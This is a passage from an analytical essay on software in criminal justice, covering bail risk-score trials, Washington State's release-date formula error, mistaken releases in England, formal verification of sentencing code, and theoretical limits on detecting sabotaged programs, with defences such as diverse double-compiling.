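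In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are generally unable to do the job these policies give them. He also warned that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software, because they can point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow its use.

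Green's proposal suits custody decisions well. The bail evidence gives no reason to expect that requiring a judge to review every recommendation will improve accuracy by itself. An agency could test whether it does by randomly assigning cases to different forms of review, for example with and without a provisional decision first. None of this affects the argument that a defendant is owed a hearing.

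### When judges get used to a tool

Another weakness of both PSA trials is that the same judges decided cases with and without the score. After seeing the PSA in dozens of cases, a judge may learn that missed court dates count heavily in it and give them great weight in cases without it too. The judge's unaided decisions would then improve, and the trial would show little difference even if the judge had learned something useful from the tool. A judge may also come to depend on the score and get worse at deciding without it, which would make the score look more helpful than it is.

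Recent papers discuss the problem but do not solve it. D'Amour points out that the Dane County method assumes that the decision in one case does not affect the outcome in another. Imai and colleagues set such spillovers aside and leave sequential decisions, where one decision can affect the next, to future research. Assigning the tool to whole courts instead of individual cases would reduce the problem, but a reliable trial would then need many courts.

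Defendants can also be arrested again during a study. In Utah, each person stayed in the same half of the trial for every arrest, so judges either always saw that person's score or never did. But whether someone is arrested again depends partly on how the court handled the first arrest, so second arrests are not a random sample. Both studies avoid this problem by analysing only first arrests. As a result, they provide less evidence about people who are arrested repeatedly during the study, for whom a score based on criminal history might matter most.

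### Learning from a rule once it is in charge

Fully delegating these decisions to a program would make these questions harder to study. The New York method worked because lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have detained. That inconsistency, which supporters of delegation want to remove, is the main source of evidence about who needs to be in jail. If a program detained everyone above a fixed cut-off, researchers could no longer check whether the cut-off was too low, because nobody above it would be released.

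An agency could deliberately preserve some of that evidence, for example by releasing a random tenth of the people just above the cut-off for detention and tracking what they do. This would be easier to defend than randomly detaining people below it, though a victim of someone released this way might disagree. D'Amour's account of the Dane County method suggests another option, which is to run two sets of decisions side by side, one more lenient than the other. This narrows the range of possible results for a third system that has never been used.

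The studies also provide little evidence against a program that can only release people. The main complaint about the PSA in Dane County was needless cash bail, but such a program would send those cases to a judge. If it followed the PSA and the judge decided the remaining cases as before, it would change the result only for the 9% of defendants whom the judge treated more harshly than the PSA recommended, reducing the share facing cash bail from 25% to 16%. In Utah, the same program would change more than half of all decisions and reduce the share facing cash bail from 82% to 29%. Nobody knows how many of the additional people released would get into trouble, because the records don't show how they would behave on release. A court could find out by trying the program on a random selection of eligible defendants.

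No trial of this kind can settle how much detention is justified. The Utah data record a missed hearing when the court issued a warrant, and a new crime when the person was arrested or cited. Neither measure includes a lost job, a child in care or a guilty plea entered to get out of jail. The results are a reason to distrust any general claim that judges or algorithms decide better, and to ask for results from the court where the software would be used, using the same cut-off.

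## Whether the software applies the law correctly

A prisoner's correct release date can be worked out from the law, the sentence and the time already served, whereas nobody can know for certain what a defendant would do if released. Mistakes in release dates should therefore be easy to find, yet one lasted thirteen years and led to thousands of people being released early.

### Washington State's wrong formula

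Between 2002 and 2015, Washington's prison department released about 3,000 people too early because its software used a wrong formula. The Washington Governor's Office report *Department of Corrections* (2016) describes how this happened. Two former federal prosecutors, Carl Blackstone and Robert Westinghouse, wrote it after interviewing 58 witnesses.

A prison sentence in Washington State can combine a base sentence with an enhancement, which is extra time for something like using a gun. Prisoners can usually earn up to a third off the base sentence through good behaviour, work and study, but nothing off the enhancement. They can also earn this "good time" in county jail while awaiting trial. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled, in *In re King*, that the Department of Corrections had wrongly denied some prisoners the good time they had earned in jail. The department introduced the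 software error when it reprogrammed its computer to comply with the ruling.

Let *B* be the base sentence in days, *J* the days spent in jail and *G* the good time earned there. When the prisoner arrives in prison, *B* − *J* − *G* days of the base sentence remain, and he can earn up to a third of them. The new program did not subtract *J*:

- correct maximum credit in prison: (*B* − *J* − *G*)/3
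- maximum credit in the program: (*B* − *G*)/3

The difference is *J*/3, so the program gave prisoners up to one extra day off for every three days in jail. In the investigators' example, a prisoner with a base sentence of 1,490 days had spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days of good time. He could properly earn another 427⅔ days of good time, but the program allowed 473⅔, which would free him 46 days early.

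The mistake affected only people with sentence enhancements, so the program still calculated ordinary sentences correctly. Nobody noticed until December 2012, when the father of a stabbing victim questioned the attacker's release date. Staff recalculated it by hand and changed it from February 5 to March 22, 2013.

The department then took more than three years to correct the program for everyone else. An assistant attorney general advised that staff need not recalculate the other dates by hand while they waited for the repair, although she knew that people would leave prison earlier than the law allowed. She also thought, wrongly, that the mistake mattered only for short base sentences; the error, *J*/3, does not depend on *B*. The IT group estimated that the repair would take about 36 hours, planned it for September 2013 and postponed it 16 times. HeraldNet's *Internal review sheds light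 on role of AG in early release* (2016) reports that the Attorney General's own review concluded that the legal advice had contributed to the delay. By the time the error became public in December 2015, staff were recalculating dates by hand, according to the department's *Good Time/Earned Time Process and Law Q&A* (2015). The IT group finished the repair on January 12, 2016.

The department counted up to 2,176 early releases before December 2011 and 1,137 in the next four years, or about 3,300 in total. But it had not checked the older files individually, and thought up to a quarter of the people in them might have been released on time, for instance because they had lost credit for misconduct. That would reduce the total to about 2,760. This uncertainty probably explains why the Washington State Senate (2016) referred to more than 3,200 people, while the journalist Austin Jenkins reported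 nearly 3,000 in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates*.

Jenkins also reported that the releases had led to two deaths. *State attorney general prison releases failed the people of Washington*, in the Peninsula Daily News, reports that one man was in jail awaiting trial over a death and would have to finish his old sentence whatever the verdict. The department's web page *Sentencing Calculation Error 2015* lists crimes that people allegedly committed when they should still have been in prison.

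### What a proof would have covered

A simplified example, not Washington's actual mistake, shows how a formal proof would handle this kind of sentence. A court imposes a base sentence of 36 months and an enhancement of 12 months. The prisoner has spent no time in jail and earns the maximum credit, which is one third of the base sentence. He should serve 24 months of the base sentence plus the full enhancement, or 36 months in total. If the program takes a third off the whole 48 months, he gets out after 32 months, four months too soon.

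With *E* for the enhancement, the specification is:

time served = *B* − *B*/3 + *E*, for every *B* and *E* of zero or more

The faulty program calculates (*B* + *E*) − (*B* + *E*)/3, which is too short by *E*/3. If testers try only sentences without an enhancement, *E* is zero and the program passes every test.

An engineer can attempt a proof by translating the program and the specification into formulas and having a tool called a solver look for values of *B* and *E* for which the two give different results. The solver would find some for the faulty program, such as 36 and 12, and would establish by algebra that there are none for a correct program. That proof would cover every combination of base sentence and enhancement, including lengths that no court has yet imposed.

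The proof assumes that a third is the right rate, although Washington limits credit to 10% or 15% for some serious offences. It also assumes that staff have entered the right number of months for each part of the sentence. The proof must also treat arithmetic as the computer does it. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives two short programs that look almost identical and are both supposed to multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30, but one returns a 33-digit number and the other an 18-digit number. Sentence calculations involve much smaller numbers, but they also involve fractions of a day, which two programs may round differently.

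A proof might not have prevented Washington's mistake. Blackstone and Westinghouse point out that the formula itself was wrong, so staff who used it by hand would have got the same wrong dates. If engineers had used that formula as the specification, they could have proved that the program followed it. The department's IT staff called a fault a "defect" only if the program failed to meet its written requirements, so the error that released thousands of people early did not count as one. If the program met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, they called the repair an "enhancement", a term unrelated to sentencing enhancements.

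The engineers would have needed a second requirement, taken directly from the law: total credit must not exceed a third of the base sentence. In the investigators' example, the limit is 496⅔ days, but the program allowed 542⅔. In 2003, an attempt to prove that the program respected the limit would have failed, as would a single well-chosen test. It would therefore be sensible for a lawyer to write such requirements from the statute before seeing the programmers' formula.

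Even the correct formula meets this requirement only if the jail awarded no more than one day of good time for every two days served. Adding the good time from jail to the maximum credit in prison gives (*B* − *J* − *G*)/3 + *G*, which exceeds *B*/3 when *G* is more than half of *J*. A solver would find these counterexamples, and somebody would then have to ask whether every county jail follows the rule. The department did audit the jails' good-time calculations in 2013, while the repair to its own program was pending.

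### Writing a statute as code

Sentencing laws are awkward to program because they usually state a general rule in one place and the exceptions in others. *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a language designed for laws like this. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together and write the code for each provision directly beneath its text. A second lawyer can then check the translation one provision at a time.

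Catala also checks for conflicts between exceptions. Suppose the general rule lets prisoners earn a third off their sentences, but one exception limits violent offenders to 10% and another limits sexual offenders to 15%. If neither exception applies to a prisoner, the program uses the general rule, and if only one applies, it uses that. If both apply and the statute does not rank them, the program stops and reports a conflict. In an ordinary programming language, the result would often depend on which exception the programmer wrote first, and people might not realise that the statute had left the question open.

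Merigoux and his colleagues translated a section of US income tax law and the rules for French family benefits into the programming language Catala, and found a bug in the French government's official benefits software. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that the main steps in converting Catala to ordinary code preserve its meaning. Like sentencing law, the tax and benefit rules have many conditions and exceptions.

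Calendars create other ambiguities. One month after January 31 could be the last day of February or a day in early March, and software libraries differ in which they return. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024), Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux added a static analysis to Catala that looks for calculations where the choice of date could change the result. They found several in the code for French housing benefits.

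A six-month prison sentence lasts 181 days if it starts on February 1 of a non-leap year and 184 if it starts on July 1. Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of Britain's National Crime Agency, found in her *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026) that unequal months contributed to mistaken releases in England and Wales. She recommended that the government consider giving every month and year a standard length when calculating sentences, or having judges announce the release date in court.

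Neither Catala nor a solver can decide what an ambiguous statute means. They can show where people must choose an interpretation, but a court may later reject that choice, as *King* rejected Washington's earlier method. The text of a law may also fail to express what lawmakers intended. In September 2024, the British government began releasing some prisoners after 40% of their sentences instead of 50%, but excluded people who had breached a restraining order. Prisons nevertheless released 38 such people because they were in custody under an older, since-repealed version of the offence. The government had to amend the legislation to close the gap. A program that compared each prisoner's offence with the list of exclusions would have released the same 38 people, and a proof would have confirmed that the program was following the list.

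Even a simple word like "age" can cause similar trouble. Bernardi and colleagues describe an English breast-screening programme whose official specification and IT system expressed age differently. In 2018, officials estimated that not receiving a final invitation to screening might have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women.

Every change in the law also requires a new specification and a new proof. A 2019 Arizona law let some people convicted of nonviolent offences earn three days off their sentences for every seven served, if they completed a programme. The radio station KJZZ reported in February 2021 that the prison department's software could not do the new calculation and that staff were doing it by hand. Unnamed employees told the station that hundreds of people were staying in prison too long as a result.

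England's release rules changed again on October 1, 2026, when a permanent early-release scheme replaced the 40% rule, and the scheme's next phase, on November 10, will free 650 people serving more than 882 but fewer than 1,163 days, according to LBC's *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding* (2026). A programmer would have to check whether the law really treats a sentence of 882 days differently from one of 883.

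### Checking a points table on every input

A person's points on a risk assessment have a correct total, although nobody can prove that the resulting score predicts correctly. Agencies can get the total wrong. NPR reported in January 2022 that mathematical and human errors had put about 14,000 federal prisoners in the wrong risk category under PATTERN. Prisoners normally have to be in one of the two lowest categories to use the credits they have earned towards early release.

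For a short points table, reviewers can rule out errors of arithmetic by trying every possible input. The Public Safety Assessment's published rules sort its nine facts into a few answers each:

| Fact about the defendant | Possible answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 20 or under; 21 or 22; 23 or over | 3 |
| Current offence is violent | yes; no | 2 |
| Another charge was pending | yes; no | 2 |
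| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | yes; no | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | yes; no | 2 |
| Earlier violent convictions | none; 1 or 2; 3 or more | 3 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | none; 1; 2 or more | 3 |
| Missed court date before that | yes; no | 2 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | yes; no | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1,728 combinations, which a computer can check in well under a second. Some cannot occur, because someone with no misdemeanour or felony conviction cannot have a violent conviction or an earlier sentence. This rules out 360 combinations and leaves 1,368. The program should reject the 360 instead of scoring them, because they can only come from a faulty record.

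Reviewers would write a second program directly from the published rules and compare the two on every combination. They could also test general requirements, such as that an additional missed court date never lowers a score. An exhaustive check can also reveal consequences that a county might not expect. The PSA flags a defendant for possible violence at 4 points. A violent charge adds 2 points, plus 1 if the defendant is 20 or younger, and a pending charge adds 1. A 20-year-old with no convictions can therefore get the flag, while a 21-year-old with the same charges has 3 points and does not. The software would be working correctly in both cases, but the county might want to reconsider using the flag.

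The local table that turns scores into recommendations is even easier to check. Two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag can produce at most 72 combinations, so officials could read every one, along with any special rules for particular charges.

This check begins after someone has correctly categorised the defendant's history. The software or a member of staff still has to calculate his age from two dates and decide whether a hearing he missed exactly two years ago counts as recent. Counties also have to decide which offences count as violent, and testing the arithmetic cannot establish whether a burglary should be one of them.

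Missing records can do more damage than either problem. Suppose a 25-year-old with no pending charge is accused of theft. In another state, he was convicted of a felony, served six months, and missed two court dates last year. With those records, the PSA gives him 4 out of 6 for new criminal activity and 5 out of 6 for missing court. If the software cannot read them, he gets 1 on both, the lowest possible score. The software adds the points correctly in both cases. In Utah, the software could not read some out-of-state records, so a court could not assume that a low score meant a clean history.

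### Correct sums from wrong records

England and Wales had a run of mistaken releases in 2025. In the best-known case, a prison in Essex released Hadush Kebatu, a convicted sex offender, on October 24 instead of handing him to an escort for deportation. The government commissioned Owens's review in response.

Real World Data Science's *Data Quality Under the Lens* (2026) argues that most such errors came from poor data, and that miscalculations and misplaced warrants caused some of the rest. That is plausible, but Owens's evidence does not support an exact share, because prisons explained their errors on forms of very uneven quality and one case often had several causes. The last column below is about whether an error-free release-date calculator would have helped in four of the 35 cases she studied in detail.

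| What went wrong | Days wrongly at large | Would a correct calculator have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overlooked an earlier sentence in the prison database and gave a robber too much credit for time in jail | 174 | Probably, since the sentence was in the database |
| A court clerk recorded a 20-week prison sentence as a non-custodial one | 255 | No |
| Staff never entered two short sentences | 579 | No |
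| A father and son had the same name and case number, and the prison released the wrong one | 5 | No |

The first man committed a firearms offence before police caught him. The second would probably have stayed free if he had not been arrested for something else, and the official total would not normally include a case like his. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error* (2026), the government's figures leave out people whom a court released before they reached prison custody, and cases where a prison correctly followed an incorrect court order.

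The ministry recorded 179 mistaken releases in the year to March 2026, 32% fewer than the year before. The earlier total, about 263, included the 38 people whose offence was missing from the list of exclusions. Without them, the fall is about 20%. The latest figure may rise, because some errors are discovered only when the person returns to custody.

In England and Wales, the Calculate Release Dates Service, introduced in 2024, works out prisoners' release dates from the prison database and has replaced 45% of paper calculations. Officials told Owens that it was 99.996% accurate. They based this on the number of bugs people had reported, which is a poor measure. Nobody reported Washington's mistake for ten years, so its program would have scored 100% by the same method. Owens had seen no persuasive evidence that the calculator was reducing errors, and noted that its results depended on the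 accuracy of the data staff entered. Prisons were still doing paper calculations alongside it.

Checking a random sample of releases by hand gives a better measure. At Owens's request, the ministry did this for 386 releases that nobody had previously identified as mistakes. It found two people who had been released too early, by two and five days, and 14 whom prisons had unlawfully held too long. Half of the 14 were held one extra day, and the longest was held 12 extra days. With only two early releases in the sample, the rate of undetected early releases could plausibly be from under 0.1% to nearly 2%. The sample also did not concentrate on complicated sentences, where errors are more likely.

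The excess of late releases is striking because the official statistics do not count them. Washington has also overlooked late releases. InvestigateWest's *Washington prisons delayed nearly a third of all inmate release dates* describes people who stayed in prison because court papers were still in the post or a counsellor notified victims late. If a government judges its software only by how few people it releases early, a program that adds a day to everyone's sentence will look like an improvement.

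### What the AI tools are for

After the Kebatu case, the government promised up to £10 million for AI tools so that prison staff could "accurately calculate sentences", according to the House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error*. Most of the tools that followed perform other tasks. The "smart inbox" reads court documents and sends them to the right prison. In its first full week of testing at Wandsworth prison in London, it found 15 misdirected warrants a day. Another tool looks for prisoners who appear in the records under different names or spellings, and a chatbot answers staff questions about sentencing policy.

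This is a reasonable division of labour, because the calculator can follow fixed rules that engineers could prove correct, while the AI handles messy documents and names, where many of the errors begin. But if the smart inbox sends a warrant to the wrong prison, or the alias checker merges two people's records, the calculator may correctly calculate a date from the wrong facts. The chatbot could also cause harm if staff relied on a wrong answer when calculating a date by hand. Sentencing experts had tested it, and its developers were still improving its accuracy when Owens wrote.

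The ministry is also spending up to £4 million on expanding the calculator, and plans to send court data directly to the correct prison record within two years. It reports that the calculator already covers 98.5% of sentence types. Owens instead says the calculator leaves out about 1.5% of the prison population's sentences. The share of sentence types and the share of prisoners' sentences would match only by coincidence, since a rare type might apply to very few prisoners.

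Linking the systems would remove much of the retyping that causes errors, but it would also remove some chances for a person to notice them. Simple cross-checks could make up for this. In March 2026 the Crown Court began hourly checks for cases in which a defendant's custody status had changed, and the ministry credits these with preventing ten mistaken releases in a month. A similar check could pause any automatic release when the court and prison records disagree. A person would have to resolve the conflict quickly, so that a prisoner did not stay locked up because his name was spelled differently in two databases.

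## Whether analysis can show that a program hides no malicious behaviour

Washington's wrong formula was an accident, but a saboteur could make a release-date calculator add 30 days to one prisoner's time in custody. No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever does something like this, but the proof of that limit rules out less verification than it may seem to.

### Why no checker works on every program

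Call a release program safe if it never gives a prisoner a later date than the law requires. Suppose a company sells a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe. Now take any computation at all, call it *P*, and write this program:

1. Run *P*, sealed off so that nothing it does can affect a release date.
2. When *P* finishes, calculate the prisoner's correct date and add 30 days.

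If *P* finishes, the program gives a wrong date and is unsafe. If *P* runs forever, the program never reaches step 2, so it never gives a wrong date and is safe. The checker's verdict therefore shows whether *P* finishes. Since *P* could be any computation, anyone with the checker could find out whether any given computation finishes.

Working out whether any given computation will finish is called the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it for every computation. If a program *H* could, we could write another program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, loops forever if *H* predicts that *D* will finish, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so *H* cannot exist, and neither can the checker.

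Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses the same construction for programs that infect files. Evans seals off *P* because it might itself do something forbidden and then run forever. The checker would then correctly report "unsafe", but that report would not show that *P* finishes.

A program that never produces a date would leave the prisoner in his cell, so it may seem odd to call it safe. The program can be changed so that it always produces a date. When it handles case number *n*, it runs *P* for only *n* steps. If *P* has finished by then, the program adds 30 days to the correct date. Otherwise, it gives the correct date. If *P* never finishes, every date is correct. If *P* finishes after five million steps, the first 4,999,999 dates are correct and all later ones are wrong. To classify the program, the checker would still have to determine whether *P* ever finishes.

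Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. One such property is never giving a date later than the law requires. The result does not cover properties of the program's text alone, such as containing the number 30, which a simple search can check.

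Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied similar reasoning to virus detection. He imagined a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either classification is wrong. A saboteur with a copy of an agency's checker could, in principle, write a program that decides releases the same way.

Cohen's conclusion still allows for any particular virus to be caught, for example by searching files for a marker that the virus leaves in them. But a virus writer who knows what the detector looks for can change the marker.

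### Why violations are easier to confirm than safety

A reviewer who has the correct rule can run a program on one input after another and check each date it gives against the rule. If the program gives a wrong date for any input, the reviewer will eventually find it, but the search could take longer than a lifetime. Even a million correct dates do not prove that the next one will be correct.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint built largely on classical results, works out this asymmetry. He imagines a gatekeeper who approves or rejects programs under written rules and must support each decision with evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. Whenever a program violates a ban such as "never extend a sentence", the record of its run up to the forbidden act is evidence of this kind. But no set of rules can provide such evidence for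 every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

If such rules existed, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of safety and evidence of a violation at the same time. One search would have to succeed, so the gatekeeper would have the universal checker that Turing's proof rules out.

Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe ones. For any such set, someone can write a program that searches for evidence, under those rules, that it is itself safe, and extends a sentence if it finds any. If the rules approved this program, it would extend a sentence, and the rules would have approved an unsafe program. So they never approve it, the search never ends, and no sentence is extended. The program is therefore safe, but the rules cannot establish that. Such a program need not be much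 longer than the rules. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple certifiers by adding fewer than 950 characters to the certifier's code.

He also gives an example that does not refer to its own code. Suppose a program searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and extends a sentence if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. The program passed tests of up to a million steps. Much longer tests would not show whether it is safe either, because no counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸.

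Some requirements are harder to check than a ban, such as a requirement that every prisoner must eventually get a date. A reviewer can't confirm that the program meets this requirement by watching it run, because it might fail on the next prisoner. The reviewer can't always confirm a violation either, because a prisoner who has waited a year might get a date tomorrow.

The same difficulty affects a requirement that some fact, such as a prisoner's race, not affect the output. Pérez-Acle studies a version of this requirement in which a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If a release program gives different dates for two files that differ only in race, it clearly violates the requirement. But if it has given a date for one file and nothing yet for the other, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the program treats them differently or is just slow.

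### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes these questions answerable. If an agency stops every program after a million steps, a checker can run the program for a million steps on a given input and see whether it does anything forbidden.

The drawback is that checking can be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, take roughly as long as the time limit itself. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished early, the program would still have time to make the prediction wrong.

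He tried this with eight checkers, writing a program against each one at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

In the worst case, then, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that blocks forbidden operations when the program attempts them. An agency could similarly have a second, very simple program reject any release date later than the end of the full sentence. This would limit the damage, but it would not stop a saboteur from adding 30 days to the date of a prisoner who was due for release after a third of his sentence. To catch that, the second program would have to calculate the correct date itself.

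Real computers also have limited memory, so a program that runs long enough without stopping must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In theory, a checker could wait for the repetition. Evans gives the example of a very cheap computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits. That memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The programs in these proofs are designed to defeat a checker. To find out how often checkers fail on other programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them did something forbidden. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

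This result gives some reassurance about accidents, but not about sabotage. Nobody was trying to hide anything in the random programs, so those that misbehaved usually did so within the first few steps. The programs were also tiny, and the share that the 8-step test missed rose steadily with program length.

For the requirement that two runs publish the same report, the tests wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the acceptable programs, and longer tests did not lower that share. In the cases that Pérez-Acle examined, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one was always ahead when the test stopped.

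### Proving that one particular program is safe

An agency only needs to know about the program it will use, and none of these theorems prevents anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The agency can also reject a program because it is too hard to check. A release-date calculator has no reason to search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture, so the agency could reject one that does without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

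The agency could go further and require suppliers to use a language in which nobody can write such programs. If the language allows a loop only when the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, every program written in it must finish. The proof about release dates then fails at its first step, because *P* can no longer be an arbitrary computation. Sentencing rules should seldom need more than this, since applying them is mostly adding, subtracting, comparing and looking things up. Reviewers can check a small points table on every input and use a solver to check a longer calculation.

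The operating system Linux already restricts some programs in this way. Users can load small programs, known as eBPF programs, into its core, but only if a verifier can first prove that they are safe. The verifier rejects everything else, including some safe programs. In another method, called proof-carrying code, the supplier provides a proof of safety with the program. The buyer's computer only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

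Pérez-Acle gives the general condition for such methods to work. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must refuse. It doesn't matter whether the list includes the remaining safe programs.

Crude lists of forbidden operations reject many safe programs. In one experiment with miniature machines, Pérez-Acle accepted only those that did not contain the forbidden operation. This admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods can do much more, at least on very small programs. In another experiment, he examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His methods correctly classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe and gave no verdict on the rest.

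An agency buying one calculator can accept an analysis that rejects some safe programs, because the supplier can rewrite a rejected program until the proof succeeds. This would be much less practical for an app store or an antivirus company, which has to deal with whatever programs people write.

Proofs take a lot of work, however. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. A release-date calculator should be easier to verify, line for line, because it does not have to manage memory or run several tasks at once. But proofs can reveal faults that other methods miss. Bernardi and colleagues mention a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing, and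 they quote Amazon engineers who say formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they know of can.

The verification software can be faulty too. Böhme cites bugs in the Linux verifier and in the solvers that proof tools rely on. One precaution is to have a second, independently written tool check the proof.

### False alarms and missed faults

Most static analysis provides much less than a full proof. A tool for ordinary code can't always give the right answer, so its designers have to decide which mistakes it will make.

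Some tools consider everything the program can do, along with some things it can't. If such a tool finds no violation, the program has none of the kind the tool looks for, but many of the tool's warnings may be false. Suppose one part of a calculator sets aside 30 extra days for anyone sentenced before 2003, and another part adds those days only for people sentenced after 2010. No prisoner meets both conditions, so the program never adds the days. A tool that considers the two conditions separately will still issue a warning.

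Other tools consider only part of what the program can do. If such a tool follows the code exactly, any violation it finds is real, but it can miss others. For example, a tool might save time by following each loop for only ten rounds. It would then miss a fault that appears only when a prisoner has eleven sentences.

The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. It was in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message and ask for it back to confirm that the connection was still working. The request stated the message's length, but the program did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords.

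To find the flaw, a tool had to detect that an outsider controlled the stated length, then trace that number to the point where the program copied the memory. A tool could instead warn about every copy whose length it could not verify. It would then have flagged Heartbleed, but along with a great many harmless copies. Programmers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so companies that sell these tools have a reason to make them less sensitive.

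Scanners that search for malicious code can also miss much of it. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages*, submitted 2,886 known malicious open-source packages to a service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs. On average, 72% of the programs failed to detect a given package, 6% flagged it, and about 21% could not read its format. In one package, the malicious code was a single line out of 13,458. Scanners may well have improved since 2022.

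A better scanner of this type would still be of little use against a sabotaged release date. Ladisa and colleagues looked for signs such as connecting to another computer, running system commands or reading sensitive files, because malicious packages usually need to do these things. A line that adds 30 days to a release date does none of them. It looks like the program's other arithmetic, and a tool can recognise it as wrong only by comparing it with the sentencing rule.

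### Why testing misses a hidden trigger

Suppose the calculator receives an eight-character notes field along with each prisoner's record, and one particular entry sets off the extra 30 days. If each character can take 256 values, there are 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ possible entries, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that a billion random tests will include the trigger is:

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 5 in 100 billion. At a million tests a second, trying every entry would take roughly 585,000 years.

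Testers who have the code can do much better than this. If the program compares the notes with a fixed piece of text, a solver can find the trigger from the code almost immediately. Testers can also record which lines run during their tests and investigate any that never do. These methods are less reliable if the saboteur has disguised the comparison, for example by storing the trigger only in scrambled form. But the disguise may itself look suspicious, because a release-date calculator has no obvious reason to scramble a notes field.

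Even long and careful testing can miss simple faults. Böhme describes Suricata, a program that detects network attacks. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, automatically running it on huge numbers of varied inputs, but they missed a one-line error that could have let an attacker crash it. Somebody eventually found the error by reading the code.

Removing unnecessary inputs is a simple way to make a trigger harder to hide. If the calculator never receives the notes field, nobody can use that field as a trigger. The same applies to names and case numbers, which a separate program can attach to the result afterwards. Some risk remains, because a prisoner's dates of birth, arrest and sentence may identify him almost as well as his name. However, the calculator does not need his date of birth unless the law makes release depend on age.

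### When the compiler adds the malicious behaviour

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the executable that the computer runs. A proof about the source code does not cover anything the compiler adds.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler that adds a secret way in when it compiles the program that handles logins. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the same sabotage to that version. The saboteur can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so reviewers who read the source of both programs will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler does not help, because the sabotaged version does the recompiling.

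A compiler of this kind could make the calculator add 30 days to one prisoner's detention, even if the calculator's source code had a flawless proof of correctness. This would take far more skill than altering the calculator directly, so a saboteur would probably try something easier first. But an agency that has ruled out the easier methods would still have to consider a malicious compiler.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a way to detect the attack. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been compiled by a copy of itself. The reviewer then does the following:

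1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a different compiler that the reviewer trusts.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The executable from step 1 will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because different compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical executables when given the same source code to compile. If an older compiler with different source code produced the suspect one, the reviewer uses the older compiler's source in step 1.

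The method works only if the trusted compiler translates the source in step 1 correctly, so it must not contain the same sabotage, though it may be slow or have unrelated faults. The suspect compiler must produce the same output every time it compiles the same code, so it cannot add anything that varies, such as the time of day. The reviewer also needs the complete source code and must trust the computers that do the compiling and the comparison.

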